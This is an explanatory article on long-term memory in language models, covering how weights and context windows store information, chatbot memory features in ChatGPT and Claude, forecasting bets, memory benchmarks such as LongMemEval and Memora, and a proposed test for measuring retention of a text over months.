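# When a GPT-4-level language model will remember a text and reason with it months later

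## Where a language model keeps what it has read

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Such a model can summarise a contract or analyse the plot of a novel, but it normally keeps nothing of a new document after the session ends. Engineers have found several ways to work around this, and forecasters have tried to guess when a model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, will take new information from a text and still reason with it months later.

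Remembering a text for months is difficult for a language model largely because of where it can store information. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that everything Claude knows about the world either went into the model during training or is part of the current context. Information added during training lasts, but adding it is slow and expensive. Anyone can fill the context in seconds, but its contents are temporary.

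### Weights, tokens and training

A language model's lasting store of what it has read is its weights, a very large collection of numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. An article on IBM's website pictures them as 577 spreadsheets with one small number in every cell. By the time the model ships, the weights are "locked in, static", as the article puts it, and changing them costs the developer a lot of money.

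Training sets the weights. A model works on tokens, which are word pieces. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, while Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters for Claude. During training, the model receives a stretch of real text and predicts the next token. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the procedure as guessing, checking and updating.

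A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, takes the words "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of only three possible continuations. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. If the real text goes on with "cat", the penalty is about 0.42; if it goes on with "car", about 2.31. Over all the training text the quantity to bring down is

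loss = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Real vocabularies contain 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Krishnamurthy puts the training text of a large model at 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

A language model picks up facts because they help it predict text. For example, a text that mentions the capital of France is easier to continue if the model's weights encode "Paris" in some form. A network spreads what it has learned across a great many weights, so a developer can't add a document by writing its contents into an unused set of them. Training on the new text changes weights that other knowledge also depends on, which can damage the older knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

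After this long first phase, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and answers questions instead of continuing them. Once they release it, its weights no longer change. The training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, was September 2021 for the original GPT-4, and OpenAI warned that the model generally lacked knowledge of later events. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the training data also contained a small amount of more recent material. Anyone who wants to know whether a model learned something new from a text therefore has to make sure that the text was not in the training data, and a publication date after the official cutoff does not quite guarantee that.

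### One document, one session

The temporary store is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the user's question, the conversation so far, any attached files, and usually instructions that the developer puts before everything else. It has a hard size limit, measured in tokens.

A good document to follow through a session is one that could not have been in any model's training data. In early 2024 the writer Steven Johnson had one, the unpublished manuscript of his history book *The Infernal Machine*. *You Exist In The Long Context* (Johnson, 2024) describes how he uploaded all of it to a version of Google's Gemini with a million-token window and asked for four places where the book hints at a coming event without revealing it. Gemini's first example was a suitcase in the preface, leaning against a doorway near the sound of a ticking clock. It connected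 the suitcase to the bombing of New York's police headquarters, about two hundred pages later. Johnson works with Google on NotebookLM, a product built around long contexts, and he chose the example himself, so this is anecdotal evidence. Some of the history would also have been in Gemini's training data, but only the manuscript contained the storytelling link between that suitcase and that bomb.

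When a user gives the model a manuscript and asks a question about it, software splits both into tokens and places them in the context window. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, given all of that text. The software samples one token, adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. The manuscript affects every step because it is part of the input each time. The model also uses its weights at every step, but they don't change.

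When the user asks a second question, the application sends everything again: the manuscript, the first question, the first answer and the new question. The model seems to remember the start of the conversation because it receives the whole transcript at every turn. To avoid repeating work, the system temporarily keeps some intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. This key-value cache can take up several gigabytes for a long text. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's specification page for a June 2026 model, lists prices for caches that last five minutes or one hour.

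A long conversation can fill the context window before the session ends. In the simplest design, the oldest tokens then drop out and no longer influence the answers. Many applications now use what Anthropic calls compaction instead, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the original conversation. The user can carry on, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

If Johnson had opened a new session the next day and asked about the suitcase without attaching the file, the plain model would not have had even a reader's hazy memory of the manuscript. The upload had not changed its weights, so the model was identical to one that had never received the manuscript.

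People often compare this with human amnesia, and the comparison is useful up to a point. On the usual account in neuroscience, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new experience quickly, and the cortex takes it over across weeks or years. Johnson likens early language models to Henry Molaison, long known as patient H.M., who lost parts of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. Molaison kept his older memories and could hold a conversation for a few moments, but he formed almost no new lasting memories. Similarly, a model with fixed weights and a small window keeps what it learned in training and can use recent text briefly, but it doesn't retain that text. Unlike a healthy brain, though, an ordinary language model has no transfer from the fast store to the slow one, because nothing passes from its window to its weights. The window can also hold several novels word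 for word, far more than human short-term memory can. And while a brain belongs to one person, a single set of weights typically serves millions of users, so anything a developer wrote into it would be there for all of them. Longer windows, which Johnson's essay treats as the cure for the amnesia, let a model use earlier text for much longer, but the model still loses that text when the session closes.

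### Why the question arose with GPT-4

GPT-4's long-term memory matters because the model could follow a text in the first place. On DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires arithmetic on the contents of a passage, OpenAI reported a score of 80.9 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 64.1 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A specialised system scored higher still, at 88.4. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile of human test takers and GPT-3.5 about the 40th. The gap was smaller on the reading and writing half of the SAT, at roughly the 93rd percentile against the 87th. These scores also reflect background knowledge and exam technique, and a minority of the exam questions were in the training data. To account for that overlap, OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. Even allowing generously for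 these factors, a model that does this well on unfamiliar passages is reasoning over the text in front of it.

The same report listed GPT-4's limitations: it was not fully reliable, it had a limited context window, and it "does not learn from experience". OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement that accompanied the release, gave the window as 8,192 tokens in the standard version and 32,768, or "about 50 pages of text", in a version with limited access. By the three-quarters rule, that is about 6,000 and 25,000 words, so a user could discuss a long article with the standard model, but not a book. At the launch price, filling the larger window cost just under two dollars, not counting the model's output, and any follow-up question meant paying for the text again.

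GPT-4 could draw conclusions from a report in its prompt, but it had no access to the report later unless someone pasted it in again. With weaker models, it had been hard to tell poor reading from missing memory. GPT-4 made the two distinguishable because it could already reason about what it read. It is therefore a sensible minimum for this question, since the remaining problem was how to make the new information last.

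The window has since grown much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the company's 2026 flagship, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, 128 times the standard GPT-4's. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for every model in its current line-up, enough for about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Whole books and folders of reports now fit. But a text still has to be placed in the window every time it is used, and a person or a program has to store it between uses.

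### How new knowledge reaches the weights today

Developers update what their models know by training a new version and releasing it for all users. Krishnamurthy says these updates come "weeks to months" apart rather than continuously after each conversation.

A new model does not always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with training data that ran to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Someone asking Fable 5 about an event of March 2026 would have needed to supply a source or let the model search for one, while Fable 5.1 might already have the answer in its weights.

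Training is a lasting way for a model to learn from text, but the developer chooses the texts and the date. A user with a particular document can't control whether it is included, though it could be. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (updated in April 2025) lists information from users among the company's three main sources of training data, and Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data may include material that users explicitly permitted for training. Even then, the document would be one among trillions of tokens, and if it surfaced at all, it would be in a later model, months after the conversation.

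### Ways round the problem

The simplest remedy is to save text outside the model, without changing its weights. An application stores notes, past chats or whole documents, then puts the relevant parts back into the context window when they might help. In the version with notes that Anthropic describes, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the user's first message. Whether this counts as remembering or only as looking things up depends on how one defines remembering.

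Alternatively, someone can fine-tune the model on the text, which means training the already trained model further on a smaller body of data. Fine-tuning changes either the original weights or a small set of added weights called an adapter. If it works, the model can answer questions about the document when its context window contains only the question.

The most ambitious idea is a model that updates itself. Some or all of its weights would change while people use it, without an engineer deciding when to train it on what it has read, and each change would build on the earlier ones. Such a model would come closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone has read a book and remembers it. But every new document would also change weights that the model needs for everything else.

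## What would count as remembering a text months later

Saying that a GPT-4-level model remembers a text months later involves four claims: the model is capable enough, the text contained information new to it, months have passed, and the model can reason with what it read. A system can meet any of these conditions in a way that proves very little, so each needs a precise definition before anyone can estimate when a system will meet all four.

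### At least as capable as GPT-4

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. In 2023 it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It was poor at competitive programming. OpenAI reported its rating on the contest site Codeforces as 392, below the 5th percentile.

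Comparing a newer model with those figures is awkward because developers now often use harder tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Codeforces, a programming test, is the only one of its text tests that also appears in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, is rated 633 and the next size up, E4B, is rated 940, though the test conditions may differ from OpenAI's. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025), a question about a rival architecture on a play-money prediction site, required a model to beat GPT-4 on at least half of the tests they had in common. By that rule, E2B would qualify based on its Codeforces rating alone, while Google's older Gemma 3 27B, rated 110, would not.

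Epoch's index is a better yardstick, since it puts old and new models on one scale. These are the scores that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4 and some smaller models:

| Model | Released | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 115.5 | 104.6–121.0 |
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
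| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 131.2 | 128.0–135.8 |
| Magistral Small 1.1 (Mistral) | June 2025 | 133.2 | 128.9–137.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 144.9 | 141.0–151.4 |

Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Magistral Small probably exceed GPT-4, although their intervals overlap with GPT-4's. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, clearly exceeds it. Microsoft trained Phi-4 with less than a twentieth of the computation that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored lower, at 121.8, so the March version is the stricter minimum.

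Even smaller models may now reach GPT-4's level. Google DeepMind says that E2B, with 2.3 billion effective weights, "roughly matches" Gemma 3 27B, though it scores lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU (60.0 against 67.6). E4B beats Gemma 3 27B on every text test for which the report gives both scores, and its weights take up only 2.3 gigabytes in the version for mobile devices. So if Gemma 3 27B is better than GPT-4, a model that fits on a phone probably is too, although this inference depends on two comparisons that are not equally strong. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists an even higher MMLU-Pro score, 79.1, for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B. But it also lists a mathematics score for that model far below its predecessor's (62.2 against 84.8), which is a reason not to rely on any one result. The general trend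 is not in much doubt, though. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

GPT-4's level is therefore a low bar for a model released in 2026, and a university group can now run memory experiments on models that clear it. The bar still rules out some models that researchers commonly use, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Because of the risk of catastrophic forgetting, the model must be at GPT-4's level both when it reads the text and when it takes the final test.

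### Information the model did not already have

The text must be new to the model, meaning that it comes from outside the original training data. In one sense every language model uses text months after reading it, and GPT-4 could reason with its training text on the day OpenAI released it. If training text counted, GPT-4 would have qualified at launch, and earlier models arguably would have too.

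The safest way to get information that is new to a model is to invent it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about fictional events in five styles (news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts), along with questions about them. They then put each question to GPT-4o twice, once "blind", with only the question, and once "informed", with the document in the context window. For their multiple-choice tests, they used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer blind, because even invented facts can be easy to guess, such as the currency used in a made-up Norwegian town.

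An invented text also stops being new once it is on the web. *FictionalQA* has been public since June 2025, and Gemma 4's main training data ended in January 2025, so the stories should be new to it. A later model may well have trained on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released the software as well as the documents, so anyone can generate a fresh set.

The information must also come from the text. Someone fine-tuning a model on a report might reasonably paraphrase it or turn it into practice questions. But if those questions include the conclusions that the test later asks for, the model can recall them instead of working them out from the report.

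### Six months on a hard disk

Time alone barely changes a computer file. A model's saved weights contain the same numbers after six months, and a stored document contains the same words. Remembering a book for six months is an achievement for a person because they have read and done so much else since, and the equivalent for a model is remembering a text after it has gone on to learn other things.

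When a model updates its own weights, learning from later documents can damage what it learned from earlier ones. In a system that keeps notes, the notes stay intact, but they pile up, and the right one becomes harder to find among similar ones. A week in which the system reads ten thousand documents is therefore a harder test of memory than six months in which it reads none, so a stated delay should include both how much time passed and how much the system took in during that time.

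Calendar time matters in practice because a developer may well replace the model within six months. Notes stored as text carry over to the replacement, since any model can read them, but an adapter generally doesn't, because it is a set of corrections to one particular model's weights.

### Reciting, answering and reasoning

A model can memorise a text's wording without being able to do much with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues separate verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces its training text exactly, from factual memorisation, in which it can answer questions about facts that appeared only in its training documents. They tested verbatim memorisation by asking models to complete the last 50 tokens of an invented document. They found that the conditions that produced exact copying may not be those that favour learning the facts. When invented documents made up half or all of the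 training samples, the models seemed to memorise only the wording, so the researchers cut the share to 5% and filled the rest with ordinary web text. Training on bare lists of the facts improved question answering the least.

A question about one fact tests little reasoning. Suppose an invented report about a ferry company says on page 3 that only the Tolvik yard services a ship called the *Maren*, and on page 19 that the Tolvik yard closes every February. A two-step question would be "In which month can the *Maren* not be serviced?" The report never mentions February and the *Maren* together, so the model has to combine the two facts. It may fail because it has forgotten one fact, or because it remembers both but doesn't connect them. A good test therefore also includes a separate question about each fact.

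### Three criteria

Whether a system has remembered a text also depends on where the information is and how it got there, which makes three criteria.

- **Broad criterion:** the whole system counts, including text it stores outside the model.
- **Weights criterion:** the information must be in the weights, but it doesn't matter who started the training.
- **Automatic criterion:** the weights must update by themselves in ordinary use, and each update must build on the last.

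Any system that meets the automatic criterion also meets the weights criterion, and any system that meets the weights criterion also meets the broad one. The date for the broad criterion must therefore come first, followed by the weights criterion and then the automatic one, though the dates may coincide. Two forecasters who name dates five years apart may agree about the technology but be using different criteria.

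The broad criterion is practical because a user who wants to know what last spring's contract implies for this autumn's budget has little reason to care where the system kept the contract. Text in a store is also easy to correct or delete. But the system has to find the right passage before the model can use it, and it may never search for a fact that nobody suspected was relevant. Knowledge in the weights is at least potentially available for every token the model produces, without a search, so someone who wants a model to notice unexpected connections across everything it has read has a reason to prefer the weights criterion. The automatic criterion also requires the model to remember without an engineer's help, which matters if it is supposed to learn from its own work as an employee does.

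The choice of criterion also changes how to run a test. Under the weights and automatic criteria, the questions are closed-book, so the tester switches off every store and search tool. Under the broad criterion, the system may use its own store, but nobody may give it the report again.

### A bet on the automatic criterion

People who bet on self-updating models have had to write the automatic criterion down as a rule. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* concerns models near the top of LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people compare answers without knowing which model wrote which. An early copy of the question had only three conditions: the model had to rank in the top ten while offering weight-based online learning, the feature had to be open to users and not just a research demonstration, and the new information had to be in learned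 parameters instead of text added to the prompt.

In January 2026 the question's creator, Samuel Knoche, found a gap in these rules. Google already let customers train an adapter for its Gemini 2.5 models, which changes parameters and was available to users. He didn't think this should count, but he wasn't sure where to draw the line if, for example, Google added a feature that trained a new adapter every day on a user's recent conversations. One trader replied that "online learning" implies learning that happens automatically in the background, unlike a fine-tuning service.

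Knoche then added two conditions. The weights must update automatically during or after user sessions, not through a manually started training job or on a slower schedule such as weekly batches. The learning must also accumulate, so an adapter that starts from scratch each session doesn't qualify. The question lists test-time training among the methods that could count, but a model whose weights changed during a conversation and then went back to their old values would fail the second condition.

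Knoche also clarified that the version people vote on does not have to learn, so a company could have an ordinary model in the top ten and sell a self-updating version of it separately. If LMArena closes, he will use an obvious successor or, if there is none, cancel the question.

The two conditions he added match the automatic criterion closely, but the bet as a whole differs from it. The bet requires a top-ten place, which is a much higher bar than GPT-4's level. Google DeepMind's largest Gemma 4 model ranked 43rd on LMArena's text leaderboard in June 2026, so a self-updating version of it would meet the automatic criterion but not the bet's ranking requirement. The bet's timing rule is also stricter. Automatic nightly updates that each built on the last would satisfy the automatic criterion, but a trader could argue that they are too slow for Manifold. The bet is easier to satisfy in another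 respect, because it requires a "demonstrated" ability to update weights with new information but sets no delay, minimum accuracy or test of reasoning. A model that forgot a document within days of learning it might therefore be enough for a YES.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the criteria to some awkward cases, assuming that each system answers the questions well six months after the text arrived.

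| Case | Broad | Weights | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model searches notes it wrote when it read the report | Yes | No | No |
| A fine-tuned model sits untouched for six months | Yes, but the delay tests nothing | Yes, but the delay tests nothing | No |
| Software retrains an adapter from scratch every night | Yes | Yes, while the report stays in the training text | No |
| A successor model trains on last year's chats | Debatable | Only if training continued from the old weights | No |

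The model with notes is the easiest to classify, but it may do the reasoning while it reads instead of months later. When it reads about the ferry company, it might write down that the *Maren* can't get a service in February. Six months later it only has to find that sentence. The broad criterion allows this, but a test of later reasoning needs questions that the model could not have anticipated. These aren't hard to write, since a report with 200 separate facts contains 19,900 pairs of them and no sensible set of notes covers every pair.

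The untouched model doesn't change during the delay, so its developer could have run the final test an hour after fine-tuning and got the same result. That result shows that fine-tuning put the information into the weights, but not whether the information would survive further learning.

Each night, the software discards the previous day's adapter and trains a new one from an archive of text. From the outside, this looks like a self-updating model, but if someone removes the ferry report from the archive, the next morning's model will have no information about the *Maren*. The nightly adapter passes the weights criterion because the information is in the weights when a user asks the question. It fails the automatic criterion, even if nobody has to press a button, because no update builds on the one before.

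The successor model is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a user discusses the ferry report with a chatbot, and the developer later includes that chat in the training data for the next version. If the developer trains the new version from scratch, the report is part of its original training data, so it isn't new information for that model. The older model never retained it. The chatbot service has learned something, but whether that satisfies the broad criterion depends on whether one regards the service as a single system. If the developer instead continues training the old weights, the same network takes in new text after its original training, which can meet the weights criterion.

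### A test that would settle it

A proper test could use the ferry report. A tester writes it from scratch, keeps it off the web, and prepares a large set of two-step questions with five answer options each, along with simpler questions about the individual facts. Before the model learns the report, the tester asks a copy of the model every question, both with and without the report in view, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did. The tester also asks the two-step questions with only one of the two relevant passages in view. If the model can answer from page 19 alone, the question doesn't require two steps.

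The tester then starts with two identical copies of the system, one that reads the ferry report and a control that never does. Ideally the control reads a different invented report of the same length and style, because some results in *FictionalQA* suggested that models might rely on the general character of the invented documents and not on the particular facts. If both copies have read something similar, any difference between them is much more likely to come from the facts about the ferries.

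The first test comes soon after the system reads the text. If the system learns from use, taking this test could refresh its memory of the facts being tested. If the model's weights are open, the tester can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. That may be impossible with a commercial chatbot, so the tester can randomly choose half the questions for the first test and save the rest for the last one.

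For the next six months, both copies read the same stream of other documents and conversations. None of it mentions the *Maren* or her owners, but some of it should be about other ferry companies with other ships and repair yards, since similar material is the most likely to cause confusion. The tester records how much each copy reads. At the end, both answer the two-step and single-fact questions and take a general test to confirm that they are still at GPT-4's level.

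*FictionalQA* supplies methods for the early part of this design, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured their models during training and did not include a delay of months.

### Measuring retention

The results give a simple measure of how much the system has kept:

retention = (a_t − c) / (a_0 − c)

Here a_0 is the system's accuracy soon after reading the report, a_t is its accuracy after the delay, and c is the accuracy of the control. Suppose the system starts at 80% and ends at 50%, while the control gets 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. Retention is then (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5, which means the system has kept half of the advantage it got from reading the report.

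With the control's score subtracted, a system that has forgotten everything scores 0 and one that has lost nothing scores 1. The fine-tuned model that sat untouched for six months therefore scores 1 automatically. The score can be negative if later reading has misled the system into giving worse answers than the control. Simply dividing 50 by 80 would give 0.625, which is too high, because a system that had forgotten everything would still score 0.25 by guessing correctly a fifth of the time.

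The formula assumes that the control's accuracy stays the same, but six months of reading about shipping might make the control better at guessing. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 30%, the tester should subtract 30 rather than 20 from the later score. Retention in the example then falls to (50 − 30) / (80 − 20), or about 0.33.

A study also has to report initial accuracy alongside retention. A system that scored 26% on both tests, against 20% for a control, would have a retention of 1 despite having learned hardly anything. With a gap that small, a few lucky guesses could also greatly change the result.

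Even the 80-50-20 example needs many questions. If each score rests on 100 questions and the errors are independent, the 95% margin of error on a retention of 0.5 is about ±0.19, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about ±0.06.

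## Conversation memory in chatbots

The easiest way to meet the broad criterion, under which text stored outside the model counts, is to save notes on one conversation and show them to the model in a later one. ChatGPT and Claude both do this, and it works tolerably well for facts about the user. It works less well for documents, because the companies designed these features to remember people, and notes about a user rarely contain much of a report the user uploaded.

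### From a remark to a prompt

*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the post in which OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, gives the example of a user who mentions in passing that she has a toddler who loves jellyfish. The model picks out the remark as worth keeping and writes a short note, which the software saves separately from the chat. When the user opens a new chat weeks later, the software adds the note to the prompt. She asks for help with a birthday card, and the model, whose weights haven't changed, suggests a jellyfish in a party hat because both the note and her request are in its context window.

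Another design keeps old conversations whole and searches them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in September 2025 that Claude had two tools for this, one that searched past chats for relevant content and one that fetched recent chats by date. According to Shlok Khemani, quoted by Willison, each new chat began without information from earlier ones, and Claude searched them only when the user asked.

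ChatGPT at the time instead kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it at the start of every new chat. Willison noticed this when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and the image included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, a place he had mentioned in earlier chats. Such a summary can supply facts that the user didn't think to ask for, whether or not they are welcome. A search tool keeps unrequested details out of the prompt, but it finds nothing until the user or the model decides to search.

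In both designs the memory is ordinary text, so it can move between models. In March 2026, Willison described Anthropic's feature for importing memories from a rival chatbot, which is just a prompt. The user pastes the prompt into the old chatbot, which lists everything it has stored, and then gives the list to Claude.

### What the companies have released

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of its users on 13 February 2024 and launched it that April. By 5 September, free users had it too. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of how the feature developed, says that the first version, called "saved memories", relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that its notes tended to go stale.

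On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a paying user's past conversations. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, began going through old chats and writing notes unprompted. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June 2025. An update in January 2026 made ChatGPT better at finding details in old chats. TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) describes one informal trial, in which a reporter asked ChatGPT what they had been asking it a year earlier. ChatGPT gave a detailed breakdown, including a run of questions about the films of Nicolas Winding Refn. The trial tested recall of the reporter's own questions, not reasoning about a text.

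The current system dates from 4 June 2026, when OpenAI began replacing the list of saved memories with a summary that the background process keeps up to date. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, lists past chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can use. It says that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". ChatGPT searches the user's history only when it judges that the extra context would help.

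Anthropic announced its own profile feature on 11 September 2025, at first only for Team and Enterprise accounts. Claude writes a summary that the user can read and edit, and keeps a separate memory for each project. Claude could already search past chats. Google's Gemini can also refer to earlier chats.

### LongMemEval, the earlier standard

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such systems remember, using 500 questions about simulated users with the answers hidden in long chat histories. The users often reveal facts indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance and mentioning in passing that they bought a car. Some questions ask for a single detail, while others require combining several conversations, working out dates or using the latest version of a fact that has changed. Thirty questions have no answer in the history, and the system should say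 so.

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested commercial chatbots on 97 of the questions, typing in three to six conversations for each and then asking the question in a new chat. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, answered 91.8% correctly when it had the whole history in its context window. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o and relying on its memory, answered 57.7% correctly. Since the model was the same, most of the loss must have come from what the memory kept or failed to supply. They found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chats went on. ChatGPT did better with the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 71.1%, although the difference is only 13 questions. Coze, a rival assistant, scored 33.0% with GPT-4o and often failed to record facts that users had mentioned indirectly.

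The products have changed a great deal since these tests. The tests also involved no real delay, because the annotators did them all within two weeks. But the losses are still striking, because the products had only three to six conversations to remember.

A separate experiment with histories of about 1.5 million tokens is more directly relevant to documents. The researchers compared storing the original exchanges with storing only summaries or extracted facts. Compression lowered accuracy overall because it removed details needed to answer the questions. But extracted facts helped on questions that combined several conversations, perhaps because they put scattered information into one simple format. The best system kept the full exchanges and used the extracted facts only as extra search labels. With the five best matches in its prompt, GPT-4o answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, up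 from 61.5% without the labels.

### Memora and facts that change

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Recall to Forgetting* that LongMemEval is too easy. By their count, 85% of its questions need evidence from no more than two earlier conversations, and its facts hardly ever change. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten professionals who add, revise and retract facts while talking to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. To answer a typical question at the end of the quarter, the assistant must draw on about 28 conversations and account for about 15 changes.

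Memora simulates a quarter with nearly 2,000 conversations per person, or about 22 a day, far more than most people have with a chatbot. It therefore tests memory under a heavy load of later material, the harder part of a delay, without an actual three-month wait.

The questions come in three kinds. Remembering questions ask for stored facts, such as the current objectives of a project. Reasoning questions require combining facts, for example by working out what is left of a budget after a series of expenses. Recommending questions ask for suggestions that fit the user's present tastes. The score penalises an answer for using information that the user has since changed or withdrawn:

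score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that appear in the answer, F is the share of the outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has three current facts to include and one outdated fact to avoid. An answer that contains all four gets P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 0.25, for a score of 0.75, whereas it would get full marks on a test that only checked for the current facts.

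Three language models judge each criterion by majority vote. They agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. The table gives scores out of 100 for the weekly and quarterly histories. The first three systems have a memory store. The last two are plain models, run here without extended reasoning and given as much of the history as fit in their context windows.

| System | Remembering, week → quarter | Recommending, week → quarter | Reasoning, week → quarter |
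|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 → 15.2 | 68.9 → 45.6 | 18.0 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 → 21.3 | 43.6 → 44.0 | 6.7 → 5.5 |

A memory store clearly helps with remembering, but much of the advantage is gone by the end of the quarter. Reasoning is poor across the study, and the best quarterly score of any system was LangMem's 11.0.

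Uddin and colleagues didn't test a good model with a good memory, so their results don't show whether that combination can reason over three months of conversation. All six of their memory systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers. The stronger models had no memory store. The study also didn't include the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude.

*When Memory Spans Months*, a post by Genies, the company where Uddin did the research as an intern, adds spot checks of newer models without a memory store. Two Anthropic models (Opus 4.7 and Fable 5), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 13 and 25 on quarterly remembering. On reasoning, they scored zero in almost every run, and only Fable 5 ever scored higher. A week of Memora is about 2,500 messages, which should fit into Fable 5's million-token window, so the window's size probably doesn't explain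 its zero on the weekly reasoning questions. But Genies used only one simulated person, an academic, which leaves five weekly reasoning questions if the questions are spread evenly. Genies also claims that even the strongest systems reach only the low 20s on quarterly remembering, which is roughly true of the models without a memory store but not of A-Mem, which scored 40.8.

### Missing facts and stale facts

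A memory system can fail to find a fact or find one that is no longer true. To see which was happening, Uddin and colleagues checked 75 wrong answers by hand. For each kind of question, they took 25 from the memory system that did best on it.

Missing facts accounted for all 25 reasoning errors and 18 of the 25 remembering errors. In one case, a user had added collaborators and a risk assessment to a project after first describing it, and the system's summary left out both. In another, a user had logged several expenses against a monthly budget, and the system said only that spending was within budget, without calculating what remained.

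In 16 of the 25 failed recommendations, the system relied on a preference that the user had dropped, and in 7 it retrieved only some of the relevant preferences. For example, it suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels.

Outdated facts become a bigger problem as the store grows. Across the six memory systems, the average penalty for using them rose from about 18 points in the weekly setting to 29 in the quarterly one, out of a possible total of 300 for the three tasks together. The penalty fell for the plain models, but only because the older conversations, including the outdated facts, no longer fit in their context windows.

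OpenAI designed its 2026 system partly to fix this. After the Singapore trip, the background process is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the user went there in July 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in the 2025 version to 82.8% in the 2026 version, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The 2026 version still got about a quarter of the cases that depended on the passage of time wrong.

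Automatic revision works better for facts about a person than for documents. If a user stops being vegetarian, the old note is only a nuisance. But if a report gives one date for a closure and a later email gives another, the user may need to know both what the report said and what is true now. A memory that keeps only the current version loses what the report said.

### A report in March and a question in September

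A 300-page version of the ferry report would be roughly 200,000 tokens long, going by the page count OpenAI gave for GPT-4's larger window. A user might upload it in March and ask about ticket prices, then start a new chat in September and ask in which month the *Maren* can't be serviced. The answer again depends on which yard services the ship and when that yard closes, two facts from distant pages.

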